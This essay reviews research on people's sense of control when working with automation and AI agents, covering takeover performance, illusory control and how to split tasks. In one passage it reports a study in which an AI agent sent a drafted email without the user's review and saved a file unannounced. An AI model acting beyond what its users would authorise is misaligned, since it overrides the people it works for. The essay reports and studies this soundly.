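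Half of the developers also admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six per cent worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. The question combined these two worries, so it isn't clear how many developers were troubled by the lack of ownership itself. Developers may not mind answering for code that feels like someone else's if they understand every line.

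In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, most of them software engineers, to describe programming with and without AI. Each person rated the same 26 statements from 1 to 5, once for each way of working.

| Statement about programming | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
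| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between different tasks | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

Deep focus fell by more than a point. It is the item closest to intrinsic motivation, since people who lose track of time are usually absorbed in what they are doing. People may start something else during the few minutes an agent works before it needs an answer, which would break up their concentration however interesting the project is. The survey didn't ask about enjoyment, so these programmers could have missed the long stretches of focus and still preferred the new way of working, like the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey.

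The last row of the table is odd, because one would expect people to write much less from scratch when AI writes code for them. Perhaps respondents counted code that an AI wrote under their direction. Or many may have used AI only lightly, since the question covered any programming with AI, not just work with agents.

Programmers with at least five years of experience reported a larger change than those with less. Averaged over all 26 statements, with scores for negative statements reversed, their ratings were 0.64 points less favourable with AI, compared with 0.10 points for the less experienced group. Carson and colleagues cite a similar result from creative work, where experts lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did. Experts have more skill for AI to displace, and may have built much of their identity on that skill.

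Mali and colleagues' survey included only 14 newer programmers, 12 of whom had spent two years or less programming without AI. They may have lost little because they had little skill to give up, or they may not know what they are missing. Nine people who had never programmed with AI expected it to be far worse than its users reported, rating it 1.27 points less favourably than programming without it. Either they had avoided AI because it wouldn't suit them, or they would have found it better than they expected.

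## Should a system preserve a feeling of control that exceeds the user's real control?

People can feel in control of results they barely influenced. In Ueda and colleagues' joystick task, people rated their control about as high when a computer secretly removed 90 per cent of their error as when they had no help. Some researchers want to produce this feeling on purpose. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, argue that operators who feel in control should also feel involved in running the system, which could help them take over when it fails. Whether this benefit justifies an illusion depends on what people lose when they feel less in control, and on whether a false feeling of control would restore it.

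### Why people take over badly

In an early experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives the kind of advice a specialist would. When the system failed, they took longer to make decisions. Along with these delays, they had poor situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. The most likely cause was that they had been passively receiving answers instead of working them out. These findings are about what people knew and how they had been thinking, so they don't show whether people felt in control.

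A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a more general trade-off. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and with worse performance when people had to go back to doing the task by hand (−0.34). The harm seemed greatest when systems selected actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared systems with and without this ability, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six reported performance after a failure, so this result is much less secure than the size of the correlation suggests.

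The meta-analysis covered performance, workload and situation awareness, but not the feeling of control, so it can't show whether people would recover better if they kept that feeling. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains poor takeovers without mentioning the feeling of control: operators miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing and forget how to control it by hand. In the experiment, 30 students had to clear boxes from a screen before they reached the centre. The computer's share of the work varied across ten levels, and it sometimes handed the whole task back to the students for a minute.

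Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, summarises research using the same ten levels. People recovered most slowly when they could queue tasks in advance for the computer. In batch processing, one of the ten levels, the person devises and chooses every strategy and the computer only carries it out. The cockpit experiment suggests that people who make all the choices should keep much of their feeling of control. If so, that feeling is a poor guide to how quickly they can take over.

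Endsley also describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, so they entered "R", its label on their map, into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the crew took over a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards their course but kept descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The crew had good reason to feel that the aircraft was obeying them, since they had chosen the destination and entered it themselves, but they needed to know where it was going.

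Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argue that feeling in control matters for safety. People pay more attention to things they control, so a driver who feels in control of the car should notice trouble sooner. In one study they cite, drivers, especially older ones, were slower to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. In another, reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still failed to prevent a crash.

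Those drivers clearly needed more than their eyes on the road to brake quickly. They may have lacked a feeling of control, or they might equally have expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Wen and colleagues themselves attribute the slow braking to drivers being unprepared to move and having to switch tasks. To show that the feeling itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping people's practice, attention and knowledge the same.

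### Feeling in control and taking risks

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) measured both people's feeling of control and their behaviour, though the behaviour was gambling rather than taking over from a machine. Students inflated balloons on a screen and earned a little money with each pump. Each balloon had a hidden bursting point, and if it burst, the student lost the money earned on that balloon, so stopping later meant taking a bigger risk.

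In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for every pump or pressed it once and let the computer keep pumping until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. So automation made them more cautious, but this probably cost them money. The bursting points ranged from the 2nd pump to the 45th. If these were all equally likely, a player who always stops after n pumps earns, on average, the value of

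n × (45 − n) / 44 pumps per balloon.

That is 10.8 for someone who stops at 17 and 10.2 for someone who stops at 15. Stopping at 22 or 23 earns the most, 11.5. The students were too cautious in both conditions, and more so with automation.

They may have had a practical reason to stop early. Doing nothing is safe when the player pumps by hand but loses the balloon when the computer is pumping, so it makes sense to leave a margin.

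The second experiment avoided this difference. The computer always did the pumping, the 43 players always had to stop it, and only the way the pumping started varied.

| How the pumping started | Rated control (1–7) | Average pumps on unburst balloons |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose the key and the moment | 5.12 | No reliable difference from the other settings |
| Player chose the moment but not the key | 4.58 | 21.7 |
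| Computer specified the key and the moment | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| Computer started by itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |

The data do not fully support Chen and Zhang's conclusion that automation reduced risk-taking entirely by reducing the feeling of control. Players felt most in control in the first setting but did not reliably take more risks in it. The computer pumped every 0.1 seconds, so the difference between 21.7 and 20.5 pumps means stopping about 0.12 seconds later.

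Another problem is that players rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew the outcome. The analysis linking these ratings to risk-taking included only unburst balloons, on which more pumps meant more money. Since success makes people feel more in control, the extra pumps may have raised the ratings, rather than a feeling of control leading players to pump more.

Two earlier balloon studies that Chen and Zhang cite come closer to changing the feeling of control directly. Damen (2019) found that people took more risks when their actions had immediate effects than when the effects were delayed. Karsh and colleagues (2021) found the same even when people hadn't noticed the delay. This suggests that immediate effects can make people bolder, though perhaps not by changing any feeling they could report.

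In Chen and Zhang's third experiment, 51 students pumped up balloons and sometimes received a warning when a balloon had reached about half its capacity. The warning appeared on 20, 50 or 80 per cent of trials, and the students knew the rate. As the warning became more reliable, their ratings of their own control rose from 3.46 to 3.91, and their average number of pumps rose from 32.5 to 37.4.

Chen and Zhang call this greater risk-taking, but the players also knew more about when the balloon would burst. The warning came between 45 and 55 per cent of capacity. If it appeared at the 30th pump, the balloon would burst between the 55th and the 67th, so a player who understood the warning could safely go well beyond 30. Players pumped more without bursting significantly more balloons. A reliable warning did not create an illusion of control, because it increased players' real control over their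 earnings as well as their feeling of control.

If a feeling of control makes people bolder, creating it artificially could help an operator who is too hesitant to override a machine, but it could also encourage a driver to follow the car in front too closely.

### Producing the feeling without the control

An irrelevant flash can increase the feeling of control. In Nakashima and Kumada's 2022 braking task, people knew that the circle would often stop regardless of which key they pressed. Something flashed in half of the automatic trials, but the flash did not affect where or when the circle stopped.

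| Experiment | What flashed | Rated control without the flash (0–10) | Rated control with the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The circle, at the keypress | 5.82 | 6.08 |
| 1 | The circle, at a random time | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| 2 | The circle, at the keypress | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| 2 | A square above the circle, at the keypress | 4.97 | 5.16 (not a reliable difference) |

A flash at a random time lowered the ratings, which would not be expected if the flash worked merely by attracting attention. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that people correctly felt they had caused the flash, and that this strengthened their feeling of having caused the stop.

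The circle never flashed on the trials where people really controlled it, so a flash meant that the keypress had not worked the brake. Without a flash, there was a 25 per cent chance that it had (15 trials out of 60). Yet people felt more in control when the circle flashed. They had no easy way to discover this mistake, because nobody told them after each trial whether they had stopped the circle.

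The effect is small, less than half a point on an 11-point scale. It also disappeared in a third experiment, where people knew they controlled every stop. Nakashima and Kumada report that people whose ratings dropped most under automation gained most from the flash (correlation 0.43), which could make the flash useful for those who feel least involved. But they calculated both the drop and the gain by subtracting the same score, the rating without a flash. If someone happens to give a few low ratings on those trials, both numbers go up, so some of the correlation would appear even if the flash helped everyone equally.

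Nakashima and Kumada (2020) tested two features of ordinary tools: a visible goal, such as the line where a car should stop, and an outcome that emerges gradually, as when a car slows down before stopping. Twenty-seven people did a similar braking task, in which a circle stopped by itself on 75 per cent of trials.

Both features made people feel more in control when the system stopped the circle and less in control when they stopped it themselves. With both together, the difference in ratings between automatic and manual trials was no longer statistically reliable. Nakashima and Kumada see this as a way to maintain the sense of agency under automation, but it also means that people could hardly tell whether they had been in control.

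Sometimes people pressed the key after the system had started braking. When the circle stopped suddenly, they rated their control at 24 out of 100 if they had pressed late, compared with 55 if they had pressed in time. When it slowed gradually, they took credit for a stop that was already under way, rating their control about the same whether they had pressed before the braking began (49) or after (55).

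Nakashima and Kumada speculate that people might feel in control without acting at all, as long as the system does exactly what they intend, and that this could solve the out-of-the-loop problem. They have shown only that people give higher ratings of control. Neither study made the automation fail and tested whether people with a stronger illusion of control took over any better. The flash also occurs only in response to a keypress, so it would not help a supervisor who watches a screen for an hour without touching it.

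### Two buttons that do less than they seem to

Suppose a lift's door-close button lights up when pressed but doesn't control the doors. The doors always close after five seconds, and people who press the button assume they closed them. Now suppose a car brakes automatically, and so smoothly that a driver who presses the pedal half a second after the car starts to slow believes the pedal slowed it.

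The illusion could make both the person in the lift and the driver more engaged. It gives the person in the lift something to do while waiting, and nothing depends on what they do. It may also keep the driver's attention on the road, which would be useful, but the driver is learning to brake too late. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in half a second. If the automatic system one day fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver will start braking about seven metres later than the system normally would, while feeling that they are braking at the usual time.

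The need to keep drivers ready to act is a better reason to involve them in braking than to deceive them about how much of it they control. A driver who regularly presses the brake has a foot near it when the system fails. That readiness comes from moving the foot, so the driver would keep it even if a display showed that the car had started braking first. The argument doesn't apply to the lift, because its passengers don't need to be ready to act.

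People may also accept a machine more willingly if they feel in charge of it. A nervous passenger who takes the lift because the button makes them feel in control is no less safe for it, but a nervous driver who accepts automatic braking because it feels like their own braking may supervise it less closely than if they knew how much the system was doing.

False confidence can also lead people to interfere. Pressing the lift button ten times does no harm, but a driver who thinks their own skill has been preventing collisions may switch the system off, or override it when it has detected something they haven't. The weaker inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment made this kind of mistake when they overruled the good system.

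After an accident, the illusion could make the driver a poor witness, a problem unlikely to arise with lift doors. A driver who believes they were in control may tell the police "I braked too late" when the car was responsible for starting to brake. Drivers are already likely to become a moral crumple zone, and such a statement would make that more likely.

Nakashima and Kumada acknowledge that designers who create an illusory feeling of control may be deceiving users. A light that shows the lift has registered a press is honest if the press does something, and so is a flash that confirms a keypress on a control panel. Designers deceive people when they let them believe that the press caused something it didn't. In the lift this does people very little harm, though they might still resent it. In the car it affects how they drive, and the manufacturer benefits from both the sale and a driver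 who accepts the blame.

People who know that a system is helping them can still feel in control, so designers can't easily justify the secrecy by claiming that the feeling depends on it. Telling people exactly what a flash means might weaken its effect, but if the feature works only while users misunderstand it, that is a good reason not to put it in a car.

### Matching the feeling to the facts

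The alternative is to calibrate users' feeling of control so that it rises and falls with their real influence. Ratings of control are only useful for comparisons, but a designer can still use them to check whether people feel more in control when they have more influence.

By this standard, the flash made things worse. In the first experiment, people rated their control 0.98 points higher when they stopped the circle themselves than when it stopped automatically without a flash. Adding a flash reduced the difference to 0.72. In the second experiment, the difference fell from 1.40 to 0.96, so the flash removed more than a quarter of it both times. A reliable warning like the one in Chen and Zhang's third experiment is a better model for designers, because it gives people more real control, which they can then feel.

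Douer and Meyer showed that people contribute little when they make good use of a system much better than themselves. If they judge their influence accurately, they may also feel little responsibility, and perhaps stop checking the system. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a related "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

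This objection is weaker if we distinguish influencing most outcomes from being able to change the one that matters. Suppose software chooses 1,000 headings, and the pilot accepts the 999 safe ones but rejects the dangerous one, preventing a possible collision. A pilot who judged their own control accurately would feel little control over most of the turns but could still feel responsible for checking all of them.

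An accurate sense of control won't by itself keep people alert through hundreds of safe headings. But falsely believing they chose the headings could make them even less alert, since they may see less need to check a decision they think was their own.

If the pilot cannot recognise the dangerous heading, a weak feeling of responsibility is accurate. Strengthening that feeling with a flash or a click would not change the risk of a collision, but it would make the pilot more likely to feel guilty after one. An airline that wants the pilot to feel more responsible could provide an independent display of the surrounding traffic and enough time to use it, so that the pilot could prevent the collision.

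## Which parts of a task should stay with the person?

A display of surrounding traffic helps a pilot only if checking the heading is still part of the job. Designers therefore have to decide how many steps to leave to people and which ones.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a system can be highly automated and still leave people with a lot of control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes instead of on a single line from manual to automatic. A phone camera is high on both. It adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaky hands, while the person previews the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to correct the focus.

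The camera manages this because the person and the software control different things. If the software also chose when to take the photo, the person would lose that choice, however good the controls were. The trade-off between automation and control still exists, but it applies to each decision rather than to the task as a whole.

Another of Shneiderman's examples is a pump that gives pain relief when a hospital patient squeezes a trigger. The squeeze signals that the patient is in pain, which sensors can't measure. The pump calculates a suitable dose and prevents an overdose. Existing pumps typically limit doses by not responding to the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes after each one. This suggests leaving people the decisions that depend on what only they know, and automating the limits they can't judge for themselves.

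Shneiderman makes exceptions for full automation in devices like airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and for full human control in activities like playing the piano or baking, which people often do for their own sake. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and stresses that too much automation and too much human control carry different risks. But the framework is an argument about design, not an experimental result. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, and leaves open how people can keep their skills and stay vigilant when they rarely have to act.

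Self-determination theory suggests designing systems to support people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. For autonomy, a system should offer as much choice over goals and methods as is safe and practical, though too many options can make people indecisive. The choices must be real, because a feeling of choice is not enough. For competence, the system should match the user's skill and leave room to improve. For relatedness, it shouldn't isolate people from their colleagues.

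People can come to care about the purpose of monitoring even when the work is dull. In 1994, Deci and three colleagues tested ways to encourage this by having people watch a screen for an occasional dot of light. People were more self-motivated when the experimenters gave a meaningful reason for the task, admitted that it was dull, or avoided words like "should" and "must". An employer can do all three without changing the machinery, but this doesn't give the operator anything more to decide.

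### Who sets the level of automation?

The division of work can change. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) distinguish "adaptable" automation, whose level the user sets, from "adaptive" automation, which adjusts itself. They prefer the adaptable kind and model it on how people delegate to one another.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to delegate. A supervisor can state a goal, give a plan, say what to avoid, say what to include, or set a policy about which outcomes matter most. A prototype for planning drone missions works like a sports team's playbook, where the coach calls a play and the players fill in the details. The supervisor can choose every route and aircraft, or make as few as five selections and let the software plan the rest. Miller says the supervisor keeps overall responsibility either way,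 but someone who made only five selections may know very little about the plan they are responsible for.

In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), the user decides how much authority the software has over each part of the task. For example, a drone might need approval to take off but have full authority over its route. The options resemble Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, but also include software that only comments on the user's own plan.

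All this takes effort, and people may not bother. When Collier and colleagues let people set a robot arm's share of control with a dial, in two-thirds of trials they didn't adjust it after starting. Adaptive automation makes such adjustments for them. *Teaming with Technology* reports that, across studies, adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance, but can erode trust when people can't see why it switches.

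It is less clear that changes in the level of automation need to depend on the operator's performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level based on performance in one group and elapsed time in another. The groups performed about equally well, but the level changed more often in the performance-based group, which complicates the comparison.

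Letting people choose the settings doesn't necessarily improve performance either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who could choose how much information the system gave about itself used the system no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting. People may still value having the choice, but accuracy scores don't measure that.

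### What people say they want to keep

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much agency they would expect to feel with each. In the researchers' model, the predicted rating is 3.37 on a five-point scale for a robot that the user operates. The rating drops by 0.87 if the robot acts by itself and by 2.00 if someone else programs or operates it. If both are true, the total drop is 0.98 smaller than the sum of the two.

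| Robot | Calculation | Expected agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 3.37 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 3.37 − 0.87 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts by itself | 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 3.37 − 2.00 | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot by programming it themselves. When someone else controlled what the robot did, whether it acted by itself made little difference to people's sense of agency. However, the description of the robot that users program also said that they could take over with a controller, which may explain part of that robot's advantage.

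People's preferences also depended on risk. They were happy for an autonomous robot to water the plants, but wanted to operate the robot themselves when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. Operating it themselves wouldn't necessarily make the child safer, and some participants doubted they could do it well.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of ratings and none of it in 16 per cent. They most wanted to delegate travel and communication, and least wanted to delegate mental health and emotional support.

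People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, but trust in the AI mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 4, each extra point of worry went with 0.08 points less desired automation, while each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more. So people may readily delegate work they would later miss, as long as they trust the AI to do it well.

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some participants clearly wanted this, including one who wanted an agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But participants explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so other participants may have wanted a final say without mentioning it.

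In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science students delegating five tasks to an AI agent called OpenClaw. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the students first.

| Task | Success (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Wanted the agent to ask first (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
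| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though it did the work well. The low approval score for the assignment check suggests that high stakes alone don't make people want to be asked. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything.

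The email also had the lowest success rating, so the study doesn't fully separate overstepped permission from errors. The agent arguably had permission, since the instructions were to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review. Perhaps people who ask for an email to be sent agree to the general idea, but don't feel they have agreed to the wording until they have read it.

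Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. The file could easily be deleted, so people object even to some actions they can undo. A short notice might be enough for a harmless action like this.

The role people say they want may not keep them motivated. These students wanted to approve the email, but in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, the students who only approved or rejected an AI's story were the least satisfied. Both results may be right. People may value approving an email to a professor because it protects them from embarrassment, which isn't a risk with a practice story, but approval may still be an unrewarding way to take part.

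### Choosing, approving or handling exceptions

A designer who can leave people only a small part of a task could have them choose the goals and options, give final approval, or handle the cases the system can't.

Most of the measured effects on people's feelings support leaving choices to them. People in the cockpit simulator felt more in control when they chose the heading, and Lee and colleagues found that people who drafted a text before using AI kept their sense of ownership. But choosing takes time, and it doesn't prepare people to take over from the system. In the research Endsley summarises, people who devised every strategy and queued the tasks for a computer were the slowest to recover when it stopped.

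Choosing can also overload people. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), people supervised four simulated drones under four levels of computer support. They did worst when the computer predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The predictions led them to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with what came next, and they became overwhelmed.

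Approval lets a person stop a mistake before it does harm, provided they can recognise it, and it usually takes less effort than planning. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. Such approvals take time but don't provide much protection.

Handling exceptions takes little of a person's time when exceptions are rare. Wall and colleagues' machine operators were more satisfied and had less downtime after they began handling most faults themselves. In Mitchell and colleagues' simulation, people did best on several measures with "management by exception", in which the software goes ahead unless the operator steps in. But drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often under this arrangement. An operator will usually notice that an assembly machine has stopped, but may not notice that a drone has picked the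 wrong target, because the drone can still appear to be working properly. Leaving exceptions to people is therefore safest when failures are obvious and the system stops by itself.

### Ten operations, two of them left to a person

Suppose an online pharmacy automates eight of the ten operations in its response to computer break-ins. *Adapt and Overcome*, based on 22 interviews and a survey of 103 people about AI teammates in incident response, recommends giving an AI more autonomy in phases where the tasks are more formal and predictable. This supports automating log collection, but it doesn't settle which two operations to leave to people.

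| Operation | Operator chooses | Operator approves | Operator handles exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect logs and alerts | System | System | System |
| 2. Find the affected servers | System | System | System |
| 3. Set the priority | **Person** | System | System |
| 4. List possible responses | System | System | System |
| 5. Choose a response | **Person** | System | System |
| 6. Check the evidence for the plan | System | **Person** | System |
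| 7. Authorise the plan | System | **Person** | System |
| 8. Carry it out | System | System | System |
| 9. Diagnose anything unexpected | System | System | **Person** |
| 10. Decide how to fix it | System | System | **Person** |

Each version is 80 per cent automated. One night, the system detects that a server is sending prescription records to an unfamiliar address. It could cut off the server, which would close the pharmacy, or block the address, which an attacker might get around. The address belongs to a backup service that the company started using that afternoon, but nobody had updated the system.

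An operator choosing whether to cut off the server has to judge whether protecting the records matters more than delivering medicines, and they can't determine that from the logs. If they cut it off, they can explain why they put privacy first. But they have no way of knowing that the alarm is false, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the diagnosis.

An operator who approves the plan can first phone the database team, learn about the backup and stop the plan. If they authorise it without phoning, it is fair to ask them why. They may not be able to explain why the system ranked privacy above deliveries, though they could have refused to accept that ranking. If they can check only the system's own summary, they are in the same position as the pilot who engages every heading.

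An operator who handles exceptions doesn't hear about the incident at first, because the system detects nothing unexpected. It closes the pharmacy, and the operator gets involved only when the server won't restart. They can take responsibility for the repair but not the closure, and they start with the least knowledge of what has happened. After a year of such repairs, though, they may know better than anyone how the system fails.

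Some invented figures illustrate how many records an attacker could copy under each version. Suppose there are 100 break-ins a month, and in each one the attacker copies 500 records a minute until the response takes effect. An operator takes 10 minutes to choose a response, or 6 to check and authorise one. If the operator handles only exceptions, five incidents a month take an hour each, and the system deals with the rest instantly.

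| Cost | Operator chooses | Operator approves | Operator handles exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's time per month | 16 h 40 min | 10 h | 5 h |
| Average records lost per incident | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Most records lost in one incident | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Leaving exceptions to the operator costs the least on average but leads to by far the worst single incident. These figures exclude the cost of false alarms, which only an operator who approves the system's actions has a good chance of catching.

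Choosing is the only one of these jobs that people can do in advance. The operator could set what Miller calls a policy, telling the system to protect prescription records even if the pharmacy has to close, but to keep the site open if only its advertising pages are affected. The system could then respond at once.

The argument for each version combines tested findings with guesses about how far they apply.

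| Step in the reasoning | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a response makes the operator feel more in control than approving one | Choosing a heading did so in a flight simulator | That this holds for security staff under pressure |
| A policy set in advance still feels like the operator's own decision | People expected to feel more agency over a robot they had taught than over one the manufacturer programmed | That they really would, weeks after setting it |
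| Handling exceptions makes the job more satisfying | Factory operators became more satisfied when they took over most faults, along with other changes to their work | That five exceptions a month are enough |
| Acting without approval allows rare but serious errors | These were more frequent under management by exception in a drone simulation | That the pharmacy's system would fail in a similar way |
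| An operator who could check the evidence can fairly answer for the plan | Nothing, because this is a moral judgement | That six minutes is enough for a proper check |

The two remaining operations needn't come from the same column. The operator could set the priorities in advance and check the evidence only when the system is about to do something drastic, such as closing the pharmacy. If that happens in 10 of the 100 incidents, the checks take at most an hour a month and the other 90 responses go ahead immediately. The operator would have a good chance of catching the false alarm and could explain why the records came first. Specialists would have to handle any exceptions the system couldn't resolve, so the operator would give up the work that Wall and colleagues' machine operators found satisfying.

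## How should a system behave while it does its share?

Once the pharmacy's operator has set the priorities, the system handles most incidents by itself, but designers still have to decide how it does so. It could display a warning before cutting off a server, or cut it off without one. It could search for affected files only on request, or start unprompted. These choices may change how much in control the operator feels, even though the system performs the same number of the ten operations either way.

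### Announcing the next action

Automation often takes a series of steps that the operator can't foresee. If people feel in control partly because events match their expectations, a message announcing the next step should help. A pilot who has just read "turning left to 240 degrees" can expect the turn and recognise it when it comes.

In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments. People supervised a simulated aircraft, and messages told them what the system was about to do. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that they also increased people's sense of control, but Le Goff and colleagues' own summary of the results mentions only acceptance and performance.

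The same review describes laboratory experiments on cues too brief for people to notice. When a cue matched the key people were about to press, they felt more in control, even though they responded no faster. In a later experiment, the cue made a difference only when the key press had an unexpected effect. These cues concerned people's own actions rather than a machine's, but if announcements work in a similar way, they should matter most when the system is about to do something unusual.

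Announcements can also encourage people to do less. In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), 60 people played a cooking game with a software partner, and half of them could see what it planned to do next. That half trusted the partner more, but they pressed fewer keys and scored no higher. They also thought the partner contributed more, and this perceived contribution rose more than its actual contribution did. Le Guillou and colleagues didn't ask how much control people felt.

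A message increases people's real control only if they have time to act on it. A pilot who reads about a turn but can't cancel it knows more about the flight without having more control over it.

### Doing what the user is about to do

According to the comparator account, users should lose little of their feeling of control when a system does what they were about to do, but faster or more smoothly.

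Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, tested this with 19 young men in a driving simulator. The men drove at about 60 km/h until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and instantly slowed to 47 or 29 km/h. They could not steer around it because of oncoming traffic, so they had to brake. In half of the 40 trials, the driver's own car started braking by itself 100 ms after the other car slowed, roughly 600 ms before a driver's foot would normally reach the pedal.

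With this help, the drivers kept a steadier speed afterwards, but not a steadier distance, and thought they had driven better. On average, they rated their control over the car's speed above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition, with no reliable difference between assisted and manual braking.

The timing may explain why. In the milder emergency, the car had to lose about 3.7 metres per second, and the system slowed it by about 5 metres per second every second. That takes

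3.7 / 5 = 0.74 seconds.

Including the initial 100 ms delay, the automatic braking finished about 0.84 seconds after the hazard appeared, just after the driver would have pressed the pedal. The driver wanted to slow down, pressed the brake and found the car going slower. The researchers hadn't mentioned any assistance, so the driver had no reason to think anything else had slowed the car. This makes the result hard to apply to real cars, because manufacturers should tell drivers what their cars do.

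The experiment also doesn't show that drivers felt just as much in control with assistance. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a loss of 0.6 standard deviations, the size they had found in an earlier study of driving automation. The published test statistic (F = 0.020) allows a rough estimate of what a smaller loss could look like:

t = √0.020 = 0.14

difference = 0.14 / √19 = 0.03 standard deviations

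margin of error = 2.10 / √19 = 0.48 standard deviations.

The true effect could therefore be a loss of about half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the earlier one. The researchers also didn't test braking that went against the driver's wishes, so they can't show that the shared intention protected the feeling of control. The help may instead have been too brief to notice.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes another study, which compared two kinds of assistance. People felt about as much in control as they did working manually when a semi-automatic system blended their path with an ideal one, but far less in control when it steered towards the goal instead. This supports helping with the movement while letting the person choose the destination.

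### How early is too early?

A system can act too soon even when it does what the user wants. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used electrical muscle stimulation to make people's fingers tap a touchscreen. Twelve participants tried to tap as soon as a target appeared, and the stimulation came at a random moment between 200 ms before the target and 400 ms after it. The participants rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

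The more time the stimulation saved, the less people felt that they had made the tap. Taps up to 80 ms faster than a person's usual reaction scored 5.13 on average, while taps 160 ms faster scored 1.89. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, which amounts to

felt agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (lead − 78))),

where the lead is the time saved in milliseconds and felt agency runs from 0 to 1.

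| Lead | Predicted agency (0–1) | Equivalent rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.79 | 5.7 |
| 40 ms | 0.66 | 4.9 |
| 80 ms | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 160 ms | 0.20 | 2.2 |

Kasahara and colleagues recommend a lead of 80 ms as an equal compromise between speed and agency, but their curve shows that agency has fallen to the middle of the scale by then. The average of 5.13 is higher because it includes all the shorter leads. A designer who cares mainly about the feeling of control should choose a lead closer to 40 ms.

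In a second experiment with 12 other people, the 80 ms lead preserved more agency than stimulating the finger as soon as the target appeared, but less than letting people tap by themselves. When people relaxed and let the stimulation do everything, their average agency rating was only 1.1, which suggests that good timing doesn't preserve agency if the person doesn't intend to move.

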